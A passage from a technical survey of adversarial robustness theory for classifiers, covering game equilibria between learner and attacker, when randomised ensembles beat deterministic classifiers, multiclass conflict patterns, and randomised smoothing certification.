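Pinot and colleagues prove that the learner always has a reason to change in this way. For any classifier, the attacker's best reply moves all the inputs of one class out of a strip beside the boundary. The other class's misclassified inputs stay there, so the classifier has the wrong label for the strip. The proof assumes that inputs of both classes occur everywhere. It works for both penalties, although an attacker penalised by distance moves each input only as far as the boundary. Pinot and colleagues conclude that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, and that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence, because the best attack changes once the network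 has adapted to the last one.

The theorem needs one more condition, because its proof assumes that the classifier has a decision boundary. If positives are more common than negatives at every point, the best classifier for unaltered data labels every point positive. No attack can change these labels, so the attacker can do no better than to leave the data unaltered, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

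### The same game without the penalty

If there is no penalty for moving inputs, the example has a pure equilibrium. The attacker shifts every positive input left by 0.5 and every negative input right by 0.5. This centres the two bell curves at +0.5 and −0.5, and the best boundary between them is still 0. The error is 30.9%, and no other attack on this classifier produces a higher error.

Pinot and colleagues call this kind of equilibrium trivial and unrealistic. An attacker playing it against a self-driving car would have to alter every image the camera might receive. Most of the attacker's moves are also pointless, since only 15% of them change the classifier's answer. If there is any penalty for moving inputs, the attacker will stop making the moves that don't change the answer, and the equilibrium disappears.

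But a small penalty changes what the players can guarantee only slightly. In the example, the learner can keep the score to at most 30.9% by using the boundary at 0. The attacker can guarantee at least 30.9% minus λ by shifting everything, whichever classifier the learner picks. The duality gap is therefore at most λ. With a penalty of 0.01, the game has no pure equilibrium, but the order of play changes the score by at most one percentage point, and randomising lowers the score the learner can guarantee by no more than that.

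This also limits what Pinot and colleagues call "no free lunch for transferable attacks", the claim that an attack designed to work on every classifier is weaker than one tailored to a single classifier. Without the penalty, the shift is not tailored to any classifier, yet it harms the learner's best classifier as much as any attack tailored to it.

### Mixing a classifier with the reply to its attacker

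The second theorem of Pinot and colleagues recommends randomising. Take any classifier $h_1$, work out the attacker's best reply to it, and let $h_2$ be the learner's best reply to that attack. The learner uses $h_1$ with probability α and $h_2$ otherwise. When the attacker pays per input moved, the mixture has a lower worst-case score than $h_1$ alone for every α with

$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1.$$

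The second classifier's probability must therefore be smaller than both λ and 1 − λ. Because it is smaller than λ, the penalty for moving an input outweighs the attacker's expected gain if only $h_2$ would get that input wrong. The mixture adds few new weaknesses, and some attacks on $h_1$ now fail part of the time. A similar theorem holds if the penalty depends on the distance moved, but the second classifier's probability must then be below λε.

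For simplicity, the proof relabels the strip on only one side of the boundary. In the example, $h_2$ then answers "positive" to the right of 0.5 instead of 0. With λ = 0.4 and α = 0.75, the results are:

| | Boundary at 0 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Score (error minus penalty) | 24.9% | 21.8% |
| Error against the attacker who pays | 30.9% | 27.8% |
| Error against an attacker who pays nothing | 30.9% | 31.4% |

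The mixture helps against an attacker who faces these penalties but slightly hurts against one who does not. As λ shrinks, the theorem allows a smaller probability for $h_2$, and the gain disappears.

Pinot and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting successful attacks in a drawing of two groups of points on either side of a straight boundary. Eight attacks succeed against the plain classifier. Adversarial training bends the boundary, which stops 5 of them but makes 4 new ones possible, leaving 7. The mixture uses the plain classifier and a second classifier with equal probability. Two of the old attacks always succeed, while the other six and three new ones each succeed half the time, so the average is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

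The drawing illustrates the trade-off but is weak evidence for the theorem. The count includes no penalty, and equal probabilities fall just outside the range that the theorem allows. The drawing also compares the mixture with only one bent boundary, and another might do as well or better.

In practice, Pinot and colleagues train one network adversarially, generate adversarial examples against it, and train a second network on those examples in the ordinary way. They report higher robust accuracy for the mixture of the two than for adversarial training alone.

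### What a missing equilibrium implies

Pinot and colleagues ask whether any deterministic classifier ensures optimal robustness against every attack, and they take the missing equilibrium to mean that none does. That depends on what "optimal" means. Suppose there are two classifiers and two attacks, with these error rates:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
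| Classifier B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Like matching pennies, this game has no pure equilibrium. A is still the most robust deterministic classifier, with a worst-case error of 0.4, although B does better against attack 2. A learner who uses A 80% of the time and B otherwise has an average error of 0.34 against either attack.

The attacker in this game can guarantee only 0.3 by moving first, so the duality gap is 0.1. If each player has a best pure strategy but the game has no pure equilibrium, there is always a gap. If a player has no best pure strategy, a game can lack a pure equilibrium without having a gap. For example, if a player must name a number greater than 0 and lose that amount, there is no best choice and hence no equilibrium, but there is also no gap. Pinot and colleagues assert that their game has a strict gap without proving that both players have best strategies.

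Pinot and colleagues' second theorem is more useful to a learner than their first, because it compares a mixture directly with a single classifier. If a best deterministic classifier exists and has a boundary, some mixture has a strictly lower penalised score. The theorem does not quantify the difference, which they note depends on the classifier and the data.

### When both players randomise

Meunier and colleagues drop the penalty and let the attacker randomise as well. In their three-point example, the learner tosses a coin to choose between two classifiers and has an adversarial risk of 3/4. If the attacker always pushes the points at 0 to the right, a learner who knows this can lower the risk to 1/2 by always using the classifier that answers +1 only on the left. If the learner tosses its coin and the attacker tosses one for each of these points, neither can gain by changing strategy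 alone, as long as the learner has only those two classifiers.

An attacker who already knows the defender's mixture gains nothing by randomising, because they can pick the worst point in each ball. Randomising helps the attacker only when they move first.

Meunier and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero when both players may randomise. The result holds for any number of labels and for very general sets of classifiers, such as all networks of one design. The loss must be bounded and must not jump upwards as an input moves away from a point. Classification error meets both conditions if the network's scores are continuous and inputs exactly on the boundary count as errors.

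The proof replaces von Neumann's theorem with a later one by Ky Fan, which allows infinitely many options. Ky Fan's theorem requires the expected loss to be linear in each player's strategy, which randomising ensures. It also requires one player's strategies to form a compact set, meaning roughly that a sequence of them cannot drift towards something outside the set. The attacker's strategies form such a set because no input can move further than ε.

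The learner may still have no best mixture, even though some mixtures have risk arbitrarily close to the optimum. An exact equilibrium exists if the learner has a finite set of classifiers, or if the parameters form a compact set and the loss never jumps downwards as they move away from any setting. Classification error can jump downwards, because a tiny change in a network's weights can shift the decision boundary so that an input that was on it is now on the correct side.

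Let $V_{\text{det}}$ be the lowest adversarial risk that single classifiers in the set can reach or approach, $V_{\text{rand}}$ the lowest for mixtures of them, and $D$ the highest risk that the attacker can guarantee by moving first. Then

$$D = V_{\text{rand}} \le V_{\text{det}}.$$

The value $D$ is the same whether or not the learner randomises, because randomising cannot help once the data are fixed. The duality gap of the deterministic game, $V_{\text{det}}-D$, is therefore exactly how much randomising can reduce the learner's worst-case loss.

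That amount is zero if every positive is more than 2ε from every negative, because a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class then has no adversarial risk. Randomising is also unnecessary if the parameter set and the loss are both convex, since the average of several parameter settings then does at least as well as a random draw from them. But Meunier and colleagues cite proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for classification error under attack.

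### Algorithms that look for the mixture

For a finite list of $L$ classifiers, Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm with a guarantee. In each round it finds the worst attack on the current mixture, measures every classifier's loss on the attacked data, and shifts probability towards the classifiers that did well. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and each attack is accurate to within δ, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds is within

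$$2\delta+2\sqrt{L/T}$$

of the optimum. With ten classifiers, exact attacks and 10,000 rounds, that is 0.063. Multiplicative weights would do better with the same attacks, guaranteeing 0.011 for the average of its mixtures.

Finding the attack is the difficult part. Even for a mixture of linear classifiers, finding one small change that fools as many of them as possible is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. A second algorithm avoids this search by sampling random points in each ball and giving more weight to those with higher losses. A parameter α controls how much extra weight the worst points get, and small values of α bring the result close to the true maximum loss. But the bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{1/\alpha}$, which is already about 22,000 for α = 0.1.

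Neither algorithm changes the classifiers themselves. For neural networks, Meunier and colleagues alternate between training the networks on attacks against the current mixture and adjusting its probabilities. This method has no guarantee. On CIFAR-10, they report robust accuracy just over one percentage point higher than that of a single adversarially trained network. Training takes about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

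Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, aim for a method that trains the networks and also has a convergence proof. Each step does three things:

- It draws a random alteration of each input, favouring those with a high expected loss. The method is projected gradient descent with added noise.
- It adjusts every network's weights to lower its loss on the altered inputs.
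- It updates the networks' probabilities by multiplicative weights.

The proof covers an idealised version that runs in continuous time and starts from a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings. To reach the stated rate of convergence over a time $T$, the parameters' speed must scale as $1/T^2$, so each setting hardly moves during the run. Nearly all the progress comes from shifting probability towards settings that were good from the start. The experiments use two to four networks that begin with random weights and learn by changing them, so the proof gives little reason to expect these networks to reach the equilibrium. The proof also requires a smooth loss, which rules out classification error.

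On CIFAR-10, four networks trained by this method were 49.4% accurate under the strongest combination of attacks that Xie and colleagues tried, compared with 47.6% for one adversarially trained network. Meunier and colleagues had reported a small gain from their method, but in this test four networks trained by it reached 47.3%, slightly less than the single network.

### Best deterministic classifiers from matching

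When there are two labels, the attacker is not penalised for changing inputs, and the learner may use any classifier, a deterministic learner can do as well as a randomised one. For a finite set of inputs, a matching argument proves this. If a positive and a negative are within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, where any fixed classifier must get one of them wrong. A randomised classifier does no better, since its two error probabilities at the midpoint add up to 1. If the attacker can pair $k$ positives with $k$ different negatives in this way, every learner makes at least $k$ errors on average.

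If no line joins two inputs in a set, the balls around the set's positives do not overlap the balls around its negatives, so the learner can label every ball correctly throughout. The learner therefore has to give up only enough inputs that every line touches at least one of them. Dénes Kőnig proved in 1931 that if lines run only between two groups, the smallest number of points that touches every line equals the largest number of joined pairs that share no points. The learner can therefore hold its errors to $k$ with one fixed classifier, and the gap is zero.

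For continuous data, the same pairing is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. In this case a pair costs 1 if its members are more than 2ε apart and nothing otherwise. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, show that the cheapest pairing determines the lowest possible adversarial risk. When the classes are equally common, that risk is

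$$\tfrac12\left(1-\min_\pi \Pr\nolimits_\pi\left[d(x,x')>2\varepsilon\right]\right),$$

where π ranges over all ways of pairing positives $x$ with negatives $x'$. In the example with two bell curves, up to 61.7% of the pairs can be within a distance of 1. Half of that is 30.9%, the risk in the equilibrium without a penalty. Pydi and Jog also work out the best classifier for several one-dimensional distributions and find that its boundary can be sensitive to the attacker's budget.

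In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) prove that the game with two labels has a pure Nash equilibrium if the learner may label any region as positive and the inputs come from a space where any two points have a midpoint, such as Euclidean space. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe this equilibrium as approximate, in which the risk of a sequence of deterministic classifiers approaches the optimum. They credit Pranjal Awasthi and co-authors with proving that, under mild conditions, a single deterministic classifier reaches the optimum.

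According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, Nicolás García Trillos and co-authors extended both results to more than two labels. The extended results do not always hold for deterministic classifiers, because with three or more labels a randomised classifier can do strictly better than every deterministic one.

### How the results fit together

The theorems concern different games:

| | Cost of moving an input | Labels | Classifiers allowed | Equilibrium |
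|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Some | Two | Any with a continuous score | No pure one, if the classifier has a boundary |
| Meunier and colleagues | None | Any number | Any given set | Mixed, at least approximately |
| Pydi and Jog | None | Two | All | Pure |

Pinot and colleagues disagree with Pydi and Jog because of the penalty for moving inputs. Both allow the learner a very wide choice of classifiers. The attack that pairs inputs off at their midpoints moves many of them without changing the classifier's answer, which a penalised attacker will not do. Which game is more realistic depends on the attacker. Someone who uploads one altered photograph faces almost no penalty for altering it, while someone who has to tamper with a camera's whole output risks discovery with every image. The usual measure of adversarial risk includes no such penalty.

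The mixtures of Meunier and colleagues can beat single classifiers because the set of classifiers is restricted. A learner limited to a few classifiers cannot label each ball freely, so the matching argument does not apply. In the three-point example, the attacker can move every point to 0, so no classifier can do better than always answering −1, but the learner's set does not include that classifier.

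The same thing happens in a larger test by Meunier and colleagues. One class was a cloud of points around the centre of a plane, and the other was two clouds, each 3 units away on opposite sides. They chose ten linear classifiers at random from those that misclassified less than 40% of the training data. Mixtures of the ten had a lower adversarial risk than the best single one when the budget was above 2. But for any budget of 1.5 or more, the attacker can pair every input of one class with an input of the other, 3 units away, and move both to the midpoint. The lowest possible risk is then 1/2, and a classifier that gives every input the same label achieves it. The 40% limit had excluded that classifier, which misclassifies half of the unaltered data.

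## When a mixture of classifiers beats a single one

In that test, mixtures could beat the best of the ten linear classifiers because, for some inputs, the attacker needed different alterations to fool different classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues turn this observation into a formula for a mixture's adversarial risk and use it to work out when mixing helps.

### The matching penny gap

Consider an input $x$ with label $y$, and a mixture μ of classifiers. A classifier is vulnerable at $x$ if some alteration within the budget makes it answer wrongly. The matching penny gap is the probability weight of all the vulnerable classifiers, minus the largest weight that one altered input can fool at once:

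$$\pi_\mu(x,y)=\mu\{h:\ h(x')\ne y\text{ for some }x'\text{ within }\varepsilon\text{ of }x\}\;-\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mu\{h:\ h(x')\ne y\}.$$

Suppose a mixture draws one of four classifiers with equal probability, and three of them are vulnerable at $x$. If the attacker can fool any two of the three with one altered input but never all three, the gap is 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4.

Averaged over the data, the first term is the average adversarial risk of the mixture's members, because it counts each member on every input where the attacker can fool it. The second term is the mixture's chance of error under the best attack on $x$, so its average is the mixture's adversarial risk. Therefore

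$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\left[R_\varepsilon(h)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\rho}\left[\pi_\mu(x,y)\right].$$

The gap is never negative, so a mixture is never less robust than its members on average. In the three-point example of Meunier and colleagues, both classifiers have a risk of 1. The gap is 1/2 at the point 0, which holds half of the data, and zero elsewhere, so the average gap is 1/4. The mixture's risk is therefore 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, as before.

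A mixture can easily beat the average risk of its members, but a learner could use the best member alone. The mixture beats its best member exactly when the expected gap exceeds the difference between the average risk and the best member's risk. If all the members are equally robust, any positive expected gap is enough.

With two classifiers the condition becomes very simple. Suppose their risks are $R$ and $R+\delta$, and that on a share $m$ of the data the attacker can fool either one but not both at once. If the learner uses the less robust classifier with probability $p\le 1/2$, the mixture's risk is

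$$R+p\delta-pm=R-p(m-\delta).$$

Mixing helps only if $m$ is larger than δ, the difference between the two classifiers' risks. In that case, the learner does best to choose between them with equal probability. Otherwise, it should always use the more robust classifier. For example, if the risks are 40% and 50%, mixing helps only if $m$ exceeds 10% of the data.

The number of classifiers in the mixture also limits the gain. An attacker can always target the vulnerable classifier with the most weight, so a mixture of $M$ classifiers has at least $1/M$ of their average risk, or half for a mixture of two.

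### Lines that cross and lines that don't

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues illustrate the formula with four points in a plane and an attacker who can move each point by up to 1. Half of the data are positives at (0, 1), and the rest are negatives, split equally between the other three points. The learner may use only linear classifiers. A line that protects the positives can protect only one of the three groups of negatives, and any other line has a risk of at least 1/2. The lowest possible risk for a single line is therefore 1/3.

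Two mirror-image classifiers reach this risk. Classifier A answers "positive" towards the upper right of the plane, and classifier B towards the upper left. Their errors under attack are:

| Point | Label | Share of data | A | B | Fair coin between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Positive | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | Negative | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | Negative | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
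| (0, −2) | Negative | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Adversarial risk | | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Choosing between A and B by coin flip helps only at the bottom point. There the attacker can fool A by moving the point up and to the right, or B by moving it up and to the left, but no point within reach fools both. The mixture's error at this point is therefore 1/2, whereas either classifier alone has an error of 1. The point is a sixth of the data, so the risk falls from 1/3 to 1/4. At each of the two upper negatives, only one classifier is vulnerable, so the mixture's error is the average of the two classifiers' errors.

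In the most extreme example, all the data are positives at a single point. The learner can choose any linear classifier whose boundary is exactly ε from that point, and inputs on the boundary count as negative. The attacker can fool any one of these classifiers by moving the point to the nearest place on its boundary, so each has a risk of 1. But each such move fools only one classifier. If the learner draws the boundary's direction uniformly at random, the attacker has no chance of picking the right one, and the risk falls to 0.

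This result depends on the budget being exactly ε. In two dimensions, an attacker with a budget 10% larger can fool about 14% of the classifiers with one move. The example also leaves out the classifier that always outputs "positive", which has zero risk.

Mixing gains nothing when the classifiers have parallel boundaries. Suppose each classifier answers "positive" within a different distance $r$ of the same shape in the plane. A move that carries a negative into a smaller region also carries it into all the larger ones, and a move that takes a positive out of a larger region also takes it out of all the smaller ones. The attacker can therefore fool all the vulnerable classifiers at once, so the gap is zero everywhere. The same argument works for any classifiers whose positive regions are nested. Randomising only the cut-off between the two labels on one network's score therefore adds no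 robustness over the best fixed cut-off.

### With two labels, some vote does at least as well

Nested classifiers also explain why randomising is never necessary with two labels if the learner has enough classifiers to choose from. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a mixture answers "positive" on input $x$. For any threshold α between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier $h^\alpha$ that answers "positive" when $h(x)>\alpha$. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that at least one of these threshold classifiers is as robust as the mixture, or more so. For a finite ensemble, the theorem follows from the matching penny gap:

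1. Draw α uniformly between 0 and 1 for each prediction, and answer with $h^\alpha$. This gives the answer "positive" with probability $h(x)$, just as the original mixture does, so the adversarial risk is the same.
2. Raising α can only shrink the region where $h^\alpha$ answers "positive". The threshold classifiers are therefore nested, and their matching penny gap is zero.
3. With a gap of zero, the mixture's risk equals the average risk of the threshold classifiers. They cannot all be worse than their own average, so at least one has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

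For a randomised ensemble, $h^\alpha$ is a weighted vote that predicts "positive" when the members predicting "positive" have a total probability above α. Ten equally likely members give only ten different votes, ranging from "positive if any member predicts it" to "positive only if all members do", and the ensemble's risk is the unweighted average of the ten votes' risks. With unequal probabilities, $M$ members give at most $2^M$ different votes.

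In the example with four points, two voting rules are possible. If one "positive" is enough, the vote is wrong on all the negatives under attack, and its risk is 1/2. If both classifiers have to say "positive", the attacker cannot fool the vote at any of the four points, and its risk is 0. Tossing a coin to choose between the classifiers has a risk of 1/4, the average of the two, so randomising does worse than the best vote in this example.

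The theorem guarantees only that some threshold works, and the best one need not be 1/2. Likewise, a classifier that adds fresh noise to each input has a deterministic counterpart that answers "positive" when the share of noisy copies labelled "positive" is above a suitable threshold α. Randomised smoothing is the special case with α = 1/2.

The attacker in this theorem faces no penalty for altering inputs, unlike the attacker in the game of Pinot and colleagues. Suppose moving an input carries a penalty of 0.4 and has a 30% chance of fooling the mixture. The attacker will leave that input alone. Against a fixed vote, the same move either always succeeds or always fails, so the attacker will make it against the 30% of thresholds where it succeeds. The mixture then has a lower penalised score than its votes do on average, and the argument fails.

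### What the vote costs

The vote may be a kind of classifier that the learner didn't have before. In the example, each original classifier divides the plane with a straight line, but the winning vote labels points "positive" only inside a wedge, which no straight line can do. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues leave open how much more complex the votes are than the original classifiers. This matters because a learner usually needs more data to choose well from a more complex set. Voting also takes more computation, because it requires running every member for each prediction, while a randomised ensemble runs only the member it draws.

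The original set already contains the weighted votes if it is closed under union and intersection, meaning that for any two classifiers in the set, it also includes one that answers "positive" when either does and one that answers "positive" when both do. Any weighted vote can be built from these two operations. A majority vote among three classifiers, for instance, answers "positive" when A and B both do, or A and C both do, or B and C both do. Randomised ensembles drawn from such a set have no advantage over its best single classifiers.

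The set of all possible classifiers is closed. So is any nested family, because the union of two nested regions is the larger one and the intersection is the smaller one. Linear classifiers are not closed, which is why mixing helped in the four-point example. A neural network can represent a union by containing two smaller networks and taking the higher of their "positive" scores, but it is then about twice as large. Networks of one fixed size are therefore not obviously closed, so the theorem does not rule out that mixtures of them may help.

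If the learner may use any classifier and a best one exists, several classifiers may tie for most robust. The attacker must then be able to fool all the vulnerable ones at the same time on almost every input. Otherwise a mixture of the tied classifiers would have a lower risk than each does alone, which the threshold theorem rules out.

### Three labels

With three labels, randomising can beat every deterministic classifier, however many classifiers the learner can choose from. Nicolás García Trillos and co-authors found the simplest example, and Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) found it independently in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*. In this example, three equally likely points, each with its own label, form a triangle. The balls around any two of them overlap, but no location is in all three balls. An equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9ε has this property.

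A deterministic classifier can protect at most one of the points, because to protect two it would have to give both of their labels to every location where their balls overlap. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least 2/3.

A randomised classifier can do better by tossing a fair coin between the two possible labels in each overlap. Elsewhere in a ball, it gives the label of the point at the centre. Wherever the attacker moves a point, the classifier is right at least half of the time, so its risk is 1/2. No classifier can do better. In each overlap, the probabilities of the two labels add up to at most 1, so if $q_i$ is the lowest chance of a correct answer for point $i$ under attack, then

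$$q_1+q_2\le1,\qquad q_1+q_3\le1,\qquad q_2+q_3\le1.$$

Adding the three lines and dividing by 2 gives $q_1+q_2+q_3\le 3/2$, or an average of at most 1/2.

A deterministic classifier assigns one label to each overlap, and it protects a point only if it assigns that point's label to both of the point's overlaps. It can do this for at most one of the three points. If it assigns a different label to each overlap, it protects none of them, and the attacker can fool it at all three. A classifier that chooses at random assigns each of an overlap's two labels half of the time, and the attacker has to guess in advance which overlap to use.

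The randomised classifier is also an even mixture of six deterministic ones. Each ranks the labels in a different order and predicts the higher-ranked label in every overlap. Each protects only the point whose label it ranks first, so each has a risk of 2/3. At each of the points, four of the six are vulnerable, but moving the point towards one neighbour fools only the three that rank the neighbour's label above the point's own. The gap is therefore 4/6 − 3/6 = 1/6, and the mixture's risk is 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2.

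The threshold argument fails here because it depends on a single number, the probability of answering "positive". Raising the threshold changes answers only from "positive" to "negative". With three labels, no single scale covers all three overlaps.

The advantage also depends on how common each label is. Dai and colleagues work out the lowest possible risk for any label probabilities. A deterministic learner does best by protecting the most common label. Tossing coins always gives a risk of 1/2, so it helps only if every label has a probability below 1/2. If the labels have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the best risk is 0.6 for a deterministic learner and 0.5 for a randomised one. If one label has a probability of 0.6, the best risk is 0.4 for both.

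If all three balls share a location, mixing never helps, because the attacker can move all the points there. The learner's best strategy is then to always predict the most common label.

### Conflicts between points

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to any finite set of points. A group of points is in conflict if their labels are all different and the balls of radius ε around them share a location. For two points, this means they have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. As in the triangle, let $q_i$ be the lowest chance of a correct answer for point $i$ under attack. The chances in any conflicting group must add up to at most 1, since the attacker can move the whole group to one place. This is the only restriction, so whenever the $q_i$ satisfy it, some randomised classifier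 achieves them.

The best randomised classifier therefore solves a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. For a deterministic classifier, every $q_i$ must be 0 or 1, so the problem is to find a set of points, no two in conflict, with the largest total weight. The randomisation gap is the difference between the two optimal values, which is how much randomising lowers the best possible risk.

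With two labels, this gap is zero by the matching argument. With more labels, conflicts between points can form an odd cycle. Suppose five equally likely points are arranged in a ring, and each conflicts only with its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of them, so its risk is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier that answers each correctly half of the time has a risk of 1/2. Two labels cannot produce this example, because alternating them around a ring of five gives two neighbours the same label.

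Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues prove that randomising can help only if the points contain at least one of three patterns:

- a group in which every two points are in conflict but the balls share no location, as in the triangle
- a ring of five or more points, odd in number, in which only neighbours are in conflict
- the reverse of such a ring, in which all pairs except neighbours are in conflict

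If one of these patterns is present, some choice of probabilities for the points gives a positive gap, but other choices may not. In the triangle, for example, there is no gap if one label has most of the data. A computer can check for the patterns efficiently, but deciding whether the gap reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method is known.

The triangle cannot occur under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual norm for images. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, so it covers an interval along each pixel's axis. If every two boxes overlap, so do every two intervals on each axis, which means all the intervals on that axis share a value. Setting each pixel to its shared value gives an image that lies in all the boxes. Under this norm, randomising can help only if there is an odd ring or the reverse of one, which takes at least five points.

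### How large the multiclass gap can be

If a learner can use any classifier, randomising can at most halve the risk, for the same reason as in repeated prediction. A deterministic classifier can give whichever label the randomised one gives more than half of the time, or any label if there isn't one. The best deterministic and randomised risks therefore differ by at most 1/2. This limit doesn't apply to the extreme example with linear classifiers, where the risk fell from 1 to 0, because that learner wasn't allowed to use the majority answer.

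The gap can come as close to 1/2 as we like. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues place $K$ equally likely points, each with its own label, at a distance of 1 from the origin along $K$ different axes. With an ℓ2 budget of $1/\sqrt2$, every two balls touch at one point, but no three balls share a point. A deterministic classifier can protect only one point, while a randomised one can be right half of the time on each, so the gap is

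$$\frac12-\frac1K.$$

With ten labels, the best deterministic risk is 90% and the best randomised risk is 50%.

They also give a construction that works for the ℓ∞ norm and does not need a separate label for every point. It starts with a small pattern of conflicts, such as the ring of five. Each step makes six copies of the pattern and adds conflicts between the copies without putting any three points in mutual conflict. This multiplies the number of points by six, but the number that a deterministic classifier can protect by at most four. Five steps from the ring give 38,880 points, of which a deterministic classifier can protect at most 5.3%, while a randomised one can still be right half the time on every point.

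These data sets are extremely artificial, because nearly every point has to be within 2ε of points with other labels and the conflicts must form a very particular pattern. Dai and colleagues studied the lowest possible risk on standard image collections, using training images as the points. The full calculation is too large. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, so about $10^{37}$ groups could be in conflict. They therefore considered only small groups, which can make the learner's problem look easier than it is and so gives a lower bound on the risk.

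They also calculated an upper bound from a classical result on how many points can be chosen without a conflict. At the budgets people use in practice, the two bounds were nearly equal. One deterministic classifier can protect any set of points without conflicts, so this suggests that randomising could lower the best possible risk very little on these datasets. Dai and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers were much further from the optimum than earlier work had found with two labels. Most of the classifiers' shortfall therefore comes from something other than a lack of randomness.

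### Optimal classifiers with other losses and costs

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) also derives the best robust classifier for cross-entropy, the loss used to train most networks. This classifier outputs a probability for each label, and no network can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy. In the triangle with equally likely points, it gives each of the two possible labels a probability of 1/2 wherever two balls overlap, for a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69). If all three balls share a location, the lowest possible loss rises to ln 3 (about 1.10).

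A network that outputs these probabilities is deterministic, but its adversarial risk depends on how a program chooses a label from them. If the program always reports the most probable label, with a fixed rule for ties, the risk in the triangle is at least 2/3. If it draws a label according to the probabilities, the risk is 1/2. Drawing labels can also increase the risk. When the three points have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the worst-case cross-entropy is lowest if the network is correct with probability 0.6 for the most common label and 0.4 for each of the other two. Drawing from those outputs gives a risk of 0.48, while always reporting the most common label gives a risk of 0.4.

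A tiny change in the data can also change the best possible risk abruptly. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give an example with equally likely points at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with its own label. The attacker can move each point a distance of up to 1, measured as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances. All three points can therefore be moved to the origin, where the best classifier gives each label with probability 1/3 and has a risk of 2/3. If the last point starts even a thousandth further left, the attacker can no longer move it to the same place as either of the others. The best possible risk then falls to 1/3, and a deterministic classifier can achieve it.

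To avoid such jumps, Kim and Kwon replace the strict budget with a cost that rises smoothly with the distance an input moves. They prove that a classifier optimal for a random sample is then close to optimal for the distribution the sample came from. In $d$ dimensions, for $d\ge3$, their bound on the expected excess risk shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Halving the bound in ten dimensions therefore takes about a thousand times as many examples. Images have thousands of dimensions, but another of Kim and Kwon's bounds depends on the dimension of the set the data occupy, which can be much lower.

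## Fresh noise at prediction time and attackers who try again

A system that adds fresh Gaussian noise to each input can output the label from a single draw, or it can draw many times and output the most common label, as randomised smoothing does. With a single draw, the attacker has to guess the noise, as in matching pennies.

### How randomised smoothing works

Cohen and colleagues start by training a network on noisy images, since an ordinary network would often fail to recognise them. Their program then labels an image and certifies the answer in four steps:

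1. Make 100 copies of the image, add separate Gaussian noise to each, and pick the label that the network gives most often.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound $p$ on the label's true probability under the noise. The method gives a bound that is too high at most one time in a thousand.
4. If $p$ is above 1/2, report the label and the certified radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

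$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This is the earlier formula for the radius, with $1-p$ as the runner-up's probability. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "dog". The lower bound is then 0.897, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.265, or about 0.63. A change of that ℓ2 length could alter 1,000 pixel values by five steps each on the 8-bit scale. The noise is far larger, with a typical length of about 194 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

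The proof considers where the other labels could be. When the attacker moves the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Suppose exactly 90% of the cloud has the right label. The worst case is that the other 10% all lies on the side the attacker moves towards, beyond a flat boundary. After a move of length $r$, the share with the right label is then

$$\Phi\left(1.28-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

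where 1.28 is $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$. With σ = 0.5, the share falls to 61% at $r$ = 0.5 and reaches 50% at $r$ = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues prove that no base classifier can do worse than this, so the majority cannot change at any shorter distance. They also prove that the radius is the best possible for a method that knows only the label probabilities.

With the same numbers, a system that answers from one noisy copy may be right only 61% of the time after a move of length 0.5, while the ideal vote is still always right.

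In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) prove that, for a single draw, a change of length $r$ can raise the probability of error by at most $2\Phi(r/2\sigma)-1$, which is 38 percentage points when $r$ equals σ. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1, they report over 82% accuracy on unaltered images and guarantee at least 45% for changes of length 0.5. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything except the current draw, but it still allows many errors.

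The ideal smoothed classifier is deterministic and needs no secrecy, but a real program has to estimate its answer from a sample of random noise. The attacker must not know that noise when choosing the image, or they could look for an image on which the sample gives a misleading count.

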